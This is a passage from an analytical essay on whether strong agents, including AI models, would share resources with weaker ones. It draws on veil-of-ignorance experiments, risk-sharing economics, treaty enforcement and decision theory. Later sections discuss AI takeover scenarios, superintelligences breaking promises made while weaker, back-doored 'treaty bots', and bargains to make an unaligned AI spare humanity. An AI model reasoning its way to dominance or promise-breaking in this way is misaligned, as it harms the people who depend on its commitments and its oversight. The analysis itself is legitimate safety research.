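Frohlich and Oppenheimer found less evidence that people were insuring themselves. If students had set floors mainly to protect themselves, the more risk-averse groups should have set higher ones, but risk aversion was only weakly related to floor levels. A group's general support for redistribution and the session's location together explained 57% of the variation in floors. Raising the stakes, for instance by giving students $40 in advance and letting them lose part of it, had no significant effect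 on the floors, though each comparison involved only a handful of groups.

The strongest evidence for fairness comes from *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023), which reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, with many trees in some fields and few in others. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the rich fields, or help the players who were worst off. Some participants knew which field they had, while others chose behind the veil, without knowing their field.

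Behind the veil, a majority told the assistant to help the worst-off. In the two largest studies, with about 890 participants each, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6 and 2.2. If half of the participants who knew their position had chosen it, odds 2.6 times as high would correspond to 72%. Two smaller studies gave larger but less certain estimates of 9.3 and 4.5. Support for the worst-off was much higher than in most of the earlier experiments, but participants had only two options, so someone who wanted a guaranteed minimum and otherwise the highest total had to pick one of the extremes.

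The researchers then asked participants to explain their choices. Coders who did not know each participant's group marked the answers that mentioned fairness or equality. In the first study, these mentions accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and political views for less. People behind the veil also mentioned fairness more often than people who knew their position.

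These figures are evidence against the idea that people chose only to insure themselves, but they probably overstate the gap between fairness and insurance as motives. Participants gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just voted to help the disadvantaged may call that fair, whatever the original motive. The fairness measure also came from a question about this choice, whereas the risk measure came from a general questionnaire. And the two motives can be hard to tell apart. One participant first mentioned the uncertainty about which field they would get, then said, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone."

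Two of the three smaller studies suggest different explanations for the veil's effect. In the one that gave the estimate of 4.5, the researchers told participants that the other three players were computer programs. Participants behind the veil were still more likely to protect the worst-off, even though there was no other person to be fair to, which suggests that they were insuring themselves. In the other, the researchers labelled the principles "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed their effects only in bar charts. The veil then had no significant effect. Someone concerned only with their own payoff should have made the same choice whether the labels were neutral or descriptive, so the words describing the worst-off seem to have affected how people thought about the decision. Each study had only about 250 participants, so neither result is secure.

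### After people learn their position

Even partial uncertainty can increase support for redistribution. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Gerber, Nicklisch and Voigt (2019) in which participants had full, partial or no information about how productive they would be. Those with partial or no information wanted more redistribution than those with full information.

A selfish person who chose a protective rule as insurance should drop it once they learn they will be strong. Weidinger and colleagues tested this by giving participants a new, randomly chosen field after the harvest and asking which principle they would choose for another round. The most relevant participants had chosen to help the worst-off, benefited from that choice, and then received a rich field. In the second study, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their position kept their principle, compared with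 30% of those who had known their position from the start.

The comparison with the informed group is weaker evidence than it looks. Informed participants in poor fields had a selfish reason to choose help for the worst-off, so many of them probably never cared about the principle. Those behind the veil did not know their field when they chose. The 66% is more informative on its own, because these people had no selfish reason to keep their choice. A commitment to fairness would explain it, but so would a wish to appear consistent. People who had first chosen the largest total harvest and then landed in a poor field were much less likely to keep their choice. Among those who had chosen behind the veil, only 29% did.

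Participants also gave up little by staying with the principle, because the extra round was hypothetical. When they knew that the other players were programs, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they kept their choice. Insurance may have been enough to make people choose the protective rule in that study, but keeping it against their own interest may depend on caring about the others. *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), by Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, describes the work as a proof of concept with a relatively small number of online participants in the United Kingdom.

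Frohlich and Oppenheimer had students live under a rule for longer while earning real money by correcting spelling mistakes. Some groups had chosen a floor in advance, and the researchers imposed one on others. After each of three rounds, the researchers taxed the students who had earned more than the floor and used the money to top up the rest. Of 105 students, 68 ranked the floor as the best principle before the work began, and 66 did after the three rounds. Average satisfaction with the rule was slightly higher at the end than at the beginning, even among those who had paid more than they received.

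However, those taxpayers had to pay whether or not they said they still liked the rule. In one condition of Hörisch's experiment, by contrast, 36 students knew from the start that they held the 12 units and could keep them all. They gave up 1.61 units on average, less than half of what students gave up behind the veil, and 53% gave nothing. These students had not chosen a rule before learning their role, so the result does not show whether an earlier commitment to fairness would have made them more generous.

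## When does a strong agent keep sharing once it knows it is strong?

Many people in Weidinger and colleagues' experiment kept supporting a protective rule after they turned out to be strong, but they gave up nothing by doing so. A selfish agent that has just learned it is strong needs a reason to share when sharing means a real loss.

Economists have studied why families in farming villages who have good harvests help neighbours who have bad ones, although no court would make them. The usual explanation is that a family's luck may turn, and its neighbours will not then help a family that refused to help them.

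### Sharing without an enforcer

The basic model has two agents and no final period. In each period, each agent receives a random income, and both agents see both incomes. Each may then give some of its income to the other. Neither can store income or bind itself to make later gifts. If either withholds an expected gift, sharing ends and each lives on its own income from then on.

A rich agent gives for the sake of its own future, even though it knows it is rich today, so sharing does not require a veil of ignorance. Kocherlakota (1993) writes in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* that "any rich agent is sure to be poor again sometime in the future". The rich agent keeps giving as long as it values the future help it would lose by stopping more than the income it could keep today.

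Kocherlakota gives an example in which this condition fails. In each period, a coin toss awards one unit of goods to one of two agents and nothing to the other. Utility is the square root of income, and the discount factor δ is 0.5. Before the first toss, equal sharing is worth 1.41 to each agent and not sharing is worth 1, so both would choose to share. After the toss, the winner can get 1.5 by keeping everything and never sharing again, so it breaks the agreement. The agents could sustain only smaller gifts. Equal sharing becomes self-enforcing only when δ is at least 0.59.

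Kocherlakota (1996) proves in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* that if two agents are patient enough, the best arrangement they can sustain eventually gives them full insurance, so neither agent's consumption depends on its luck. If they are less patient, the best arrangement always leaves them with some risk.

In the 1993 paper, two agents that face the same risks can also sustain an equal division of the total whenever they can sustain any other fixed division. An agent with a small fixed share has the most to gain by leaving when it happens to be rich, and equal shares keep that temptation as low as possible for both. Self-interest can therefore favour equal shares even among agents that don't care about fairness, provided they are equally likely to be strong in the long run.

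A threat to end all sharing may not seem believable, because carrying it out also hurts the agent that was cheated. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, describe a more believable punishment, in which sharing continues but on terms that leave the offender no better off than it would be alone. The victim then receives all the benefit of continued sharing, so it has no reason to forgive.

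### How long can one agent stay strong?

In Kocherlakota's example, the winner of one coin toss is as likely as the loser to win the next. Power usually lasts longer than that. Suppose instead that in every period the stronger of two agents receives 9 units of income and the weaker receives 1. Utility is again the square root of income, which corresponds to a risk aversion (γ) of 0.5, a little below GPT-5.6 Sol's in large gambles. After each period the agents change places with probability s, so a strong spell lasts 1/s periods on average.

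If the agents share equally, each has 5 units in every period, worth √5 or about 2.236. The total value of equal sharing is therefore √5/(1 − δ). Let S be the value of never sharing to an agent that is strong now, and W its value to an agent that is weak now. Since √9 = 3 and √1 = 1,

S = 3 + δ[(1 − s)S + sW]

W = 1 + δ[(1 − s)W + sS].

Adding the two equations gives S + W = 4/(1 − δ), and subtracting them gives S − W = 2/(1 − δ + 2δs). It follows that

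S = 2/(1 − δ) + 1/(1 − δ + 2δs).

The weak agent always gains from sharing, so only the strong agent might leave. It stays if √5/(1 − δ) is at least S, which simplifies to

s ≥ 1.618(1 − δ)/δ.

At δ = 0.95, equal sharing is self-enforcing only if s is at least 0.085, which means strong spells last less than about 12 periods on average.

Smaller gifts survive longer spells. Suppose that whichever agent is strong gives the other a tiny amount ε. The gift costs the strong agent ε/6 in utility, because the square root rises slowly at 9, but it is worth ε/2 to an agent with only 1. The strong agent therefore gains from the arrangement if the time it expects to spend weak, discounted for delay, is more than a third of the time it expects to spend strong. Starting from strength, those discounted times are

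strong: ½[1/(1 − δ) + 1/(1 − δ + 2δs)]

weak: ½[1/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ + 2δs)].

The condition then becomes s > 0.5(1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.95, s must exceed 0.026, so strong spells must last less than about 38 periods. If s is below 0.026, no constant transfer, however small, is self-enforcing. The table shows the best arrangement the two agents can sustain at δ = 0.95.

| Switching probability, s | Average strong spell, in periods | Gift from strong to weak | Strong and weak after the gift |
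|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 0 | 9 and 1 |
| 0.03 | 33 | 0.3 | 8.7 and 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.0 | 7.0 and 3.0 |
| 0.07 | 14 | 3.3 | 5.7 and 4.3 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 4 | 5 and 5 |

More patient agents can sustain sharing through longer spells. At δ = 0.99, the limit for equal sharing rises from 12 periods to about 61, and the limit for any sharing rises from 38 to about 198. Greater risk aversion also raises both limits. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.95, agents can sustain equal sharing through spells of up to about 33 periods, and some sharing through spells of up to about 152. A risk-neutral agent never shares to insure itself.

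At s = 0, a strong agent shares nothing, however patient it is, because it will never need help in return. Both thresholds are above zero for every δ below 1. A strong agent acts on its own estimate of s, so one that wrongly believes its lead is permanent will behave as if s were zero, and one that wrongly expects to fall soon will share more than it needs to.

The agent may also be able to change s. At δ = 0.95, sharing equally forever is worth 44.7 in utility to the agent, while making its lead permanent and keeping 9 units in every period would be worth 60. The insurance motive therefore gives a strong agent a reason to share only while it cannot secure its position by giving up less than it would by sharing.

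Two other assumptions matter for AI agents. The first is that income cannot be stored. Unused computing hours do disappear, but an agent that could convert them into savings while it was strong would have less to fear from exclusion. The second is that the agents take turns being the stronger one. An AI model that has been overtaken rarely regains the lead, so it can seldom return a newer model's help.

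### Partial sharing in three Indian villages

When full insurance is out of reach, the best arrangement depends on how the two households divided their income last time. Ligon and colleagues describe this with an updating rule. For each combination of incomes, there is a range of ways to divide the total that would keep both households in the arrangement. The households keep their last division if it is still within that range. If not, they change it by the smallest amount that brings it back into the range.

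(Strictly, the rule applies to the ratio of the households' marginal utilities, which measures how much one more unit would matter to each of them. If both households have γ = 1, this is the same as applying it to the division of consumption.)

Ligon and colleagues illustrate the rule with two households that each have a 10% chance of losing half their income in any year. With γ = 1, they can sustain full insurance in the long run if δ is above 0.965, but cannot sustain any sharing if it is below 0.855. If normal income is 200 and δ is 0.95, a household that loses 100 receives about 47 from the other under the rule, compared with 50 under full insurance. In later years, when both have normal incomes, it pays the other about 4.

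These payments resemble interest on a loan, but the arrangement differs from ordinary debt. A household that has another bad year on its own receives 47 again, however much it has already paid back. If the other household is the next to have a bad year alone, the old debt disappears and the roles reverse. A household that has to give a lot today receives something extra later, so it is willing to give more than it would as a pure gift.

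The test of the model used six years of survey data from three villages in southern India, covering 34 households in Aurepalle, 36 in Shirapur and 36 in Kanzara. The households insured each other heavily but incompletely. If they had fully pooled their risks, each household's consumption would have followed the village total, regardless of its own luck. Instead, when a household's share of village income changed, its share of consumption changed in the same direction, by about 28% as much in Aurepalle, 12% in Shirapur and 13% in Kanzara.

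The model fitted the data better than either full pooling or no sharing. Its predictions correlated with actual consumption at 0.73, 0.62 and 0.76 in the three villages, compared with 0.60, 0.57 and 0.69 for full pooling. It also did better than a simpler model in which households make gifts but forget who gave in the past.

However, the model could not explain all of the data at once. Ligon and colleagues estimated it in two ways. When they fitted it to changes in each household's share of consumption, it captured the response to good and bad years well in Shirapur and Kanzara, but predicted less than half the actual response in Aurepalle. It also predicted much more inequality between households than the villages had. Wealthier households consumed less than the model predicted they could insist on.

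When the researchers fitted the model to levels of consumption instead, it matched the actual distribution more closely but predicted that consumption would barely respond to income. The two versions also imply different reasons why households kept their promises. In the first, the fear of losing future help was enough, and penalties such as social disgrace were close to zero. In the second, the penalty for breaking a promise was equivalent to losing 12% to 21% of consumption every year.

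Ligon and colleagues suggest that richer households may be more averse to risk than the model assumes, that they may be larger and so need less per person, or that leaving out savings distorted the results. Altruism is another possible explanation. They cite work by Foster and Rosenzweig, which found that altruism made sharing easier to sustain in India and Pakistan, but also a study of Philippine rice farmers that found little sign of altruism. The villages are therefore evidence that self-interest can sustain a good deal of sharing, but weaker evidence that it explains how equal the villagers were.

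### A laboratory test

In *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment*, Charness and Genicot (2008) removed family ties and reputation by pairing 94 participants anonymously in a laboratory. In each round, both partners received a fixed income, a random draw gave one of them an extra 200 units, and either could then send units to the other. After every round, the pair continued with a known probability, 80% in some sessions and 90% in others, which served as the discount factor. The researchers paid each participant for one randomly chosen round, so nobody could rely on good and bad rounds averaging out.

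People who received the extra 200 gave away 23.7 units on average when the chance of continuing was 80%, and 49.5 when it was 90%. When the partners had the same fixed income, a gift of 100 would have made them equal. Even in the 90% sessions, people gave nothing in 24% of these decisions. More cautious people gave more. After a lucky draw, a participant who had put 30 of 100 units into a risky investment before the experiment gave about 26 units more than one who had put in 80. Simple generosity would not explain why people gave more when the chance of continuing was higher, and it would explain why cautious people gave more only if generous people also happen to dislike risk.

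Lucky participants shared less when the partners began unequal. They gave 47.5 units on average in matches where both partners had a fixed income of 70, and 34.2 in matches where one had 20 and the other 120. Of the 94 participants, 60 gave more on average in equal pairs and 32 gave more in unequal ones. These results went against earlier theoretical work by Genicot, which had predicted that inequality would usually increase sharing because the poorer partner has so much to lose from exclusion that it will give more to avoid it.

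The poorer partners gave the least, at 25.6 units, compared with 42.9 for the richer ones. Charness and Genicot suggest that people coordinate or identify more easily with someone in the same position. A poorer partner who had a lucky draw may also have felt that they were still poorer overall.

That feeling would have been justified. Under full insurance, each partner would hand over 100 units whenever it was lucky, leaving the poorer partner with 120 in every round and the richer one with 220. Insurance would remove the ups and downs but not the 100-unit gap between them. Agents that differ in lasting ability could face the same situation, and the weaker one may see little reason to call the rule fair.

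The experiment tested the effect of patience but not of lasting power. Both partners had an even chance of getting the extra 200 in each round's draw, so s was always 0.5 and no one had reason to expect to stay strong for long.

### When the strong agent divides everything

Unlike a lucky farmer, who controls only one harvest, a party in government may control the whole budget. *The Dynamics of Political Compromise* (Dixit, Grossman and Gul, 2000) studies two parties that must divide a fixed amount each period. The party in power can divide it however it likes, and the parties' political strength shifts at random. Ligon and colleagues point out that this is close to an insurance problem in which chance gives everything to one side, which then decides how much to hand over.

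Dixit and colleagues find that the ruling party's share depends on both its past and present strength. A party that once had overwhelming support, and has since slipped to a narrow majority without losing power, may still receive more than a party that has only ever had a narrow majority. This follows from the updating rule: the first party won a larger share at its peak, when it had the most to gain from ending the compromise, and nothing has since forced the division to change.

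They also find that limits on power can backfire. Requiring a supermajority, meaning more than a simple majority of votes, may lead to less compromise. A limit can also backfire in the two-agent example if an outside authority guarantees the weak agent a floor of 3 units. With δ = 0.95 and s = 0.09, the agents can sustain equal sharing without the floor, so the weak agent gets 5. With the floor, a strong agent that refuses to share has less to fear from becoming weak, because it will still get 3. The agents then can't sustain any sharing beyond the floor, so the weak agent gets 3. If strong spells last 50 periods, however, the agents would share nothing without the floor, so the floor raises the weak agent's share from 1 to 3.

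Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011) prove in *Power fluctuations and political economy* that when groups take turns in power, the longer power tends to last, the smaller the set of fully efficient divisions they can sustain. Longer spells in power mainly raise what a group can get by seizing everything now. A group that has lost power still cares about the future because it can still benefit from an agreement. The result is nearly the opposite of what the economists Mancur Olson and Martin McGuire suggested when they compared a long-lived dictator with a roving bandit. They argued, roughly, that a secure ruler treats others better than an insecure one because it can look further ahead.

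The same paper compares what groups want before and after they know who is in charge. In a numerical example, the group in power has a 60% chance of keeping it for another period in one society and a 90% chance in the other. Before anyone knows which group will rule first, both groups prefer the society where power changes hands more often. Once one group is in power, it may prefer the other society. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore see no strong reason to expect societies to move towards more frequent changes of power.

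However, a ruling group that already has a very favourable agreement can lose from greater persistence, because the next group to take power will also be hard to remove and will demand more.

In this model the powerless have some leverage because they produce part of the output. If the ruling group seizes everything, the others stop working and the group has only what it produces itself. The weak agents in the shared pool of computing time have no such leverage, because the machines keep running whether or not those agents cooperate.

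### Fairness among foragers

Agents may not adopt equal sharing even when it is self-enforcing. Giving nothing is also an equilibrium if each agent expects the other to give nothing, and so are many arrangements in between. The game theorist Ken Binmore argues in *Natural Justice* (2005) that human fairness norms evolved as a way to choose among such equilibria.

*The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) describes food sharing among animals as insurance against hunger. Vampire bats die if they go several nights without blood, and a bat that has fed will sometimes regurgitate blood for a hungry roostmate, especially one that has helped it before. Human foragers faced a similar risk. Binmore reports a strong consensus among anthropologists that the hunter-gatherer societies surviving into the twentieth century had no bosses and shared food, especially meat, very equally. The consensus does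 not extend to societies after the invention of farming.

Binmore thinks that people came to use something like Rawls's original position for everyday decisions of this kind. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) argues that this would produce utilitarian norms if there were a strong leader or other outside enforcer, as Harsanyi's reasoning suggests, but that it produces egalitarian norms without one. This is because nobody has to accept the result of an imagined lottery over positions. A person who drew the worse position could ask for another draw, so the only stable agreements are those that give neither party a reason to ask.

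However, Binmore uses "egalitarian" to mean that each party starts from what it would have without an agreement, and the parties divide the gains in proportion to their social "worth". Suppose Adam would have 6 alone, Eve would have 2, and cooperation adds 4 that they can divide freely. If their worth is equal, they end up with 8 and 4, and the gap between them stays at 4. If Adam's worth is three times Eve's, they end up with 9 and 3, and the gap grows to 6. The rule does not by itself narrow the gap between strong and weak.

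The weights also change over time. Binmore expects social evolution to adjust people's ideas of worth until the fair division matches the one that hard bargaining would produce. If so, an agent that stays strong for a long time has little to lose from fairness, because the norm will gradually come to reflect its strength. The mechanism is most egalitarian when agents start with roughly equal bargaining power.

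Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, questions whether selfish foragers would have needed a sense of justice. Binmore's account requires them to have watched each other closely enough to catch and punish cheats, and Seabright argues that feelings about justice would then have given them no further advantage. Binmore can reply that punishment explains why foragers kept to a rule but not how they settled on the same one, which leaves a fairly modest role for the sense of justice.

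Binmore's own evidence suggests that insurance was only part of why foragers shared food. They hoard when they think they can get away with it, and share mostly because others will punish them if they do not. In some societies, a person may grab food from someone who has too much, and the owner cannot resist if the rest of the group approves.

In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that foragers stayed equal because ordinary members of a band united against anyone who tried to dominate them, including skilled hunters who tried to use meat to gain authority. The band began with criticism and ridicule, and could go as far as expelling or killing the person.

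This is coalition pressure rather than insurance. A hunter under pressure would have to share even if every hunt succeeded, whereas one who shares as insurance does so because the next hunt may fail. In the two-agent example, a large enough penalty makes equal sharing self-enforcing even at s = 0. Forager equality is therefore poor evidence of what a strong agent would do if the weak had no way to hurt it.

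### When strong agents leave together

Strong agents can form coalitions too. Bold points out in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* that the usual models of larger groups are inconsistent, because they assume that a whole group can coordinate on sharing but that members who leave together cannot. If those who leave can keep insuring each other, exclusion is a much weaker threat.

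Suppose that 30 of 100 agents are strong today. A strong agent that expects to become weak wants support afterwards, but it doesn't need that support to come from the 70 weak agents. The 30 strong agents could agree to support only those in their own group that become weak, and give nothing to the 70 that are already weak. Their pool would start with 9 units per member, compared with 3.4 in a pool of all 100.

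*An ergodic theorem for multi-period mutual insurance* (Armstrong, 2026) proves a result of this kind for very large populations. If agents in the same position can leave together whenever that would benefit them, each ends up no better off than if it had insured itself only with others in its position. The theorem assumes that agents are neither altruistic nor envious and that the arrangement ends at a known time, so it does not directly apply to the endless exchanges in the two-agent example.

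A breakaway pool would also have an enforcement problem, because once some of the 30 had become weak, those still strong could leave again and form a smaller pool without them. Armstrong's solution is a version of a tontine, a fund that members pay into at the start and in which those who lose their claim leave their share to the rest. It works because members pay before they know who will need the money.

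## Can an agent bind itself before it learns how strong it is?

Most agreements, unlike a tontine, leave the payment until the outcome is known, so the parties have to trust the winner to pay. In Forethought's race between two great powers, each would gladly agree in advance to take 5,000 units, but whichever pulls ahead can then break the deal and have 10,000. Forethought points out that sanctions and a damaged reputation do not deter a power that is about to become unbeatable. The hope of future help, which keeps villagers sharing, does not deter a winner that never expects to need help. An agent that wants insurance against permanent weakness therefore needs a way to bind itself and its rivals before any of them knows who will win.

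Parties often cannot hand over in advance what they promise to share. They can put money in escrow, where a neutral holder keeps it until they know the outcome, but escrow cannot hold wealth that does not exist yet. If governments later auction new resources, such as rights to sunlight in space, people can stake today's money and the winner can bid with it. If governments hand the resources out instead, people would have to promise part of a future windfall, and courts in most common-law countries will generally not enforce a promise of income from a contract that nobody has made yet. Agents that share computing time face the same difficulty as people promising a windfall, since they cannot deposit hours on machines that no one has built.

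Parties that wait for better enforcement also stand to gain less from a deal. Forethought shows that the joint gain shrinks, on average, as news arrives, even when one side is already ahead. Suppose one power has an 80% chance of winning, which puts the joint gain at 8,409 units. If news is equally likely to move that chance to 99% or to 61%, the gain will either fall to 879 units or rise to 9,688, for an average of 5,284. The expected gain is therefore largest early on, when the methods of enforcing a deal are least tested.

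### Enforcement that the parties build themselves

Great powers have no court above them, so they would have to enforce the deal themselves. They could grow in step, with each side keeping roughly its agreed share of resources and retaliating if the other grows too fast. This would replace one huge decision with many small ones. The parties may also have to stay vulnerable on purpose, so that no single breach is decisive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons for this reason. Forethought suggests that two AI powers might likewise preserve a way for each to disable the other's systems, though it would lose its own in the process. But a power might still secretly build the technology it needs to break away.

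A deal could also have a time limit. It might cover only resources that will be useful within 20 years, with new talks near the end of that period. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. However, the insurance could run out just when one side is weak and needs it. The stronger side will demand better terms in the new talks, so both sides may race to be stronger by then.

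Each side could instead hand some decisions to AI systems that carry out the treaty even against their owner's wishes. Such a system might retaliate against a breach even when retaliation has become pointless, or damage its own side if that side breaks the terms. The rival would have to check that the system works this way, which may be no easier than checking compliance with the treaty itself.

The most ambitious option is a jointly built enforcer, such as an impartial military under the control of AI systems. The risk is that a world police force strong enough to do its job would also be worth seizing. Forethought hopes that jointly designed AI systems could be tamper-proof and easy to verify. It is unsure whether enforcement would work, but is more hopeful than not. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a version in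 which two superintelligent systems supervise the construction of a third that both trust, and gradually hand over power to it.

Guive Assadi, a writer who works at an AI company, calls this kind of enforcer a treaty bot. In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Assadi gives two ways it could fail. One party might hide a back door in it while building it, or a less sophisticated party might be unable to design or inspect it properly. Sharing the weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, would not solve the problem, because these networks are opaque even to themselves.

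An agent that expects to fall behind should therefore help build the treaty bot while it can still check the work. Even then, AI models face a problem that great powers do not, because next year's strongest model may not exist when this year's models build the bot, and so won't have agreed to the treaty. The bot would need enough power to control a newcomer more capable than any of the bot's builders.

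### Promises that the other side can check

Agents that can read each other's code may not need an enforcer. The MIRI essay explains this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each decide whether to inform on the other. Each serves two years if both stay silent and three if both inform. If only one informs, the informer serves one year and the other serves four. Informing saves a prisoner a year whatever the other does, so two selfish prisoners both inform and serve three years.

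MIRI researchers studied programs that play this game after reading each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. They proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if their programmers wrote them in different languages. A program that would defect against FairBot gains nothing, because FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too. In the same way, an agent's future conduct can affect a deal today if its partner can predict that conduct.

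This protection depends on being able to read the other side. A later program, PrudentBot, cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it but exploits some that would cooperate regardless. The MIRI essay compares a party that cannot read its partner to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. For a buyer who cannot tell them apart, the purchase makes sense only if the chance of getting a working car is above 80%. But sellers who recognise such a buyer will offer the broken cars. Similarly, a strong agent could keep its promises to partners able to inspect it and break those it made to everyone else, without losing any deals with the first group.

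The essay concludes that people should not expect a superintelligence to honour a deal it made when it was weaker. It adds that the agent making a promise may differ greatly from the one that has to keep it, much as adults do not feel bound by promises they made at age four. An agent that becomes strong by redesigning itself would have to preserve the commitment through every redesign, and its partners would have to verify that it had.

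These arguments are most convincing when the gap in ability is very large. Between agents of similar ability, a rough check might be enough, since the car buyer only needs to be more than 80% confident. But a weak agent needs protection most when the gap is large, and by then it may be unable to check anything.

### Honouring a bargain that never took place

Under some decision theories, an agent would share even if nobody could force it to. The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict your choices, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again.

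Before the toss, being someone who would pay was worth (½ × $10,000) − (½ × $100) = $4,950 on average, even though paying now seems to gain you nothing. With advance notice, you could have signed a contract that would cost you $1,000 if you refused to pay, but you can't do this because Omega appears only after the toss.

Updateless decision theory tells an agent to choose the policy that looked best before it learned its situation, and to stick to it. An updateless agent therefore pays the $100. In *The Hour I First Believed*, a half-joking essay from April Fools' Day 2018, the blogger Scott Alexander connects this reasoning to Rawls. He imagines a poor person asking a rich one for charity. The poor person argues that their positions could have been reversed, and that the poor person would then have given if the rich one would have done the same. An updateless agent might agree, even if it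 were certain to stay rich. Imagining that it did not know its position would then give it a reason to act, but Rawls's thought experiment does not give a selfish agent such a reason.

The answer depends on which earlier moment the agent reasons from. The two agents in the previous section had incomes of 9 and 1, and each one's utility was the square root of its income. Here, a single draw makes one of them strong forever. If they always share equally, each gets a utility of √5, or about 2.236. If they never share, an agent with probability p of being strong has an expected utility of 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. It prefers equal sharing only if p is below about 0.62, and if p is above 0.75 it would reject even a small transfer from the strong agent to the weak one.

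An agent that reasons from a time when the odds were even will share equally after it wins. If it reasons from a later time, when it already had an 80% chance of winning, it will share nothing. Both moments came before the draw, so the theory needs a further reason to prefer one. Without one, a strong agent could choose whichever moment excused it from sharing.

An agent could also reason as if it had not yet been created and might turn out to be any agent, including one that would never be strong. This would extend its concern to everyone. But no agent has ever been in that position, so a selfish agent may ask why this imagined ignorance should count.

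A similar doubt applies to paying the $100. *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes cases where the updateless choice benefits the agent that makes it from cases like Nesov's, where it benefits other possible selves. After the coin lands tails, the agent no longer believes that the self who would have received $10,000 exists. Whether paying has a higher expected value depends entirely on the probabilities the agent started with.

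Defenders of updateless theories often reply that agents who follow them end up richer on average. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's closely related theory, rejects this as a test of rationality. It considers an agent facing two transparent boxes. One always holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box. People who take only the second box usually leave with $1 million, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000. But the agent can see that taking both adds $1,000. According to the critique, taking both is therefore rational, even though the predictor rewards people who would take only one.

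Anthony DiGiovanni raises a more practical objection in a comment on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. An agent that pays in a truly one-off counterfactual mugging loses real resources, so competition should favour agents that refuse. Competition would also disfavour a strong agent that gave away computing time to honour an imaginary bargain.

A symmetrical version of the case makes paying look better. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. People who pay always leave with $9,900, while people who refuse leave with nothing. Payers actually receive the reward because Omega responds to what they are disposed to do. But a different predictor could just as easily reward refusal. A reader of Nesov's post imagines No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have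 refused Omega. If an agent doesn't know which of the two it will meet, it should be disposed to pay Omega only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%.

In practice, an agent that is still uncertain about its future does not need to settle these disputes. If it can alter itself so that it will share after winning, and others can verify this and will do the same, it has an ordinary selfish reason to make the change. It needs an updateless theory only if it learned it was strong before it could make the change.

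### When the losers have counterparts who won

Soares has argued in a MIRI essay that decision theory will not save people from a misaligned superintelligence. If people would have released the AI whether or not it was going to keep its promise to them, he explains, it would lose nothing by breaking the promise and so would have no reason to keep it.

The strongest reply is that someone outside an AI's world could reward it for a small concession. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi imagines that some civilisations like ours build safe superintelligence and then run many realistic simulations of worlds where an AI is about to take over. If a simulated AI leaves people alive and free on their one planet, the civilisation running the simulation gives it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harms them gets, at best, a server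 to run on.

An AI that has just taken over a world cannot yet tell whether that world is a simulation. If it values every planet equally, sparing people loses it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if the world is simulated. It should spare them if it thinks the chance of being in a simulation is above 1 in 11 (about 9%). Matolcsi's terms also require the AI to change its own code so that it can never harm the people it spared, and to do so before it is intelligent enough to find out whether the world is simulated. Because the AI would bind itself while still uncertain, it would not have to choose later whether to keep a bargain it knew to be pointless.

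Soares doubts that the winners would have enough resources to do this. Matolcsi quotes a calculation in which people are 75 lucky coin flips away from success, a chance of about 1 in 40 billion trillion. The few worlds that succeeded would struggle to secure even one star for the others. Matolcsi thinks success is far more likely than that. Matolcsi also sees no reason to calculate the odds from today rather than from 200 years ago, when much less about the outcome was settled, so the result again depends on which earlier moment is chosen.

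Soares also suggests that the winners might prefer to use their planets for something else. This is the original commitment problem again, since the winners already know they have won when they have to give up the planets. Matolcsi answers that only some of them need to do so, and promises to do it personally out of concern for friends and children in the worlds that failed. The AI in this proposal acts from self-interest, but it receives the planets only if the winners are altruistic or keep their word. If they hand the planets over, the bargain could save lives, though it would leave the AI with almost everything.

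### Similar agents deciding alike

A strong agent might also share because its choice is evidence of what similar agents will choose elsewhere. In episode 48 of AXRP, host Daniel Filan explains the idea to Assadi with an example of two agents in different galaxies that cannot easily communicate. Each could do something the other would value. If each works out that the other will help only if it helps too, both help and both benefit. Researchers call this acausal coordination because neither agent's action affects the other's.

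Assadi accepts the idea when the agents know enough to simulate each other, but not when they know nothing about each other. One can imagine entities with any preferences, including one that punishes whatever another rewards, and nobody can trade with all of them. Filan replies with an argument from Caspar Oesterheld, who has written about cooperation across a very large universe. Some distant civilisations probably evolved much as ours did, and a fraction of those probably reason in similar ways, so we can infer something about what they want. Filan adds that evolution is less likely to produce beings intent on wrecking such cooperation, because they would gain little by doing so. Assadi thinks a shared evolutionary origin is too weak a constraint. His objection is weaker for AI agents that run on the same machines, because they may be copies of one model or have learned from much the same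 data.

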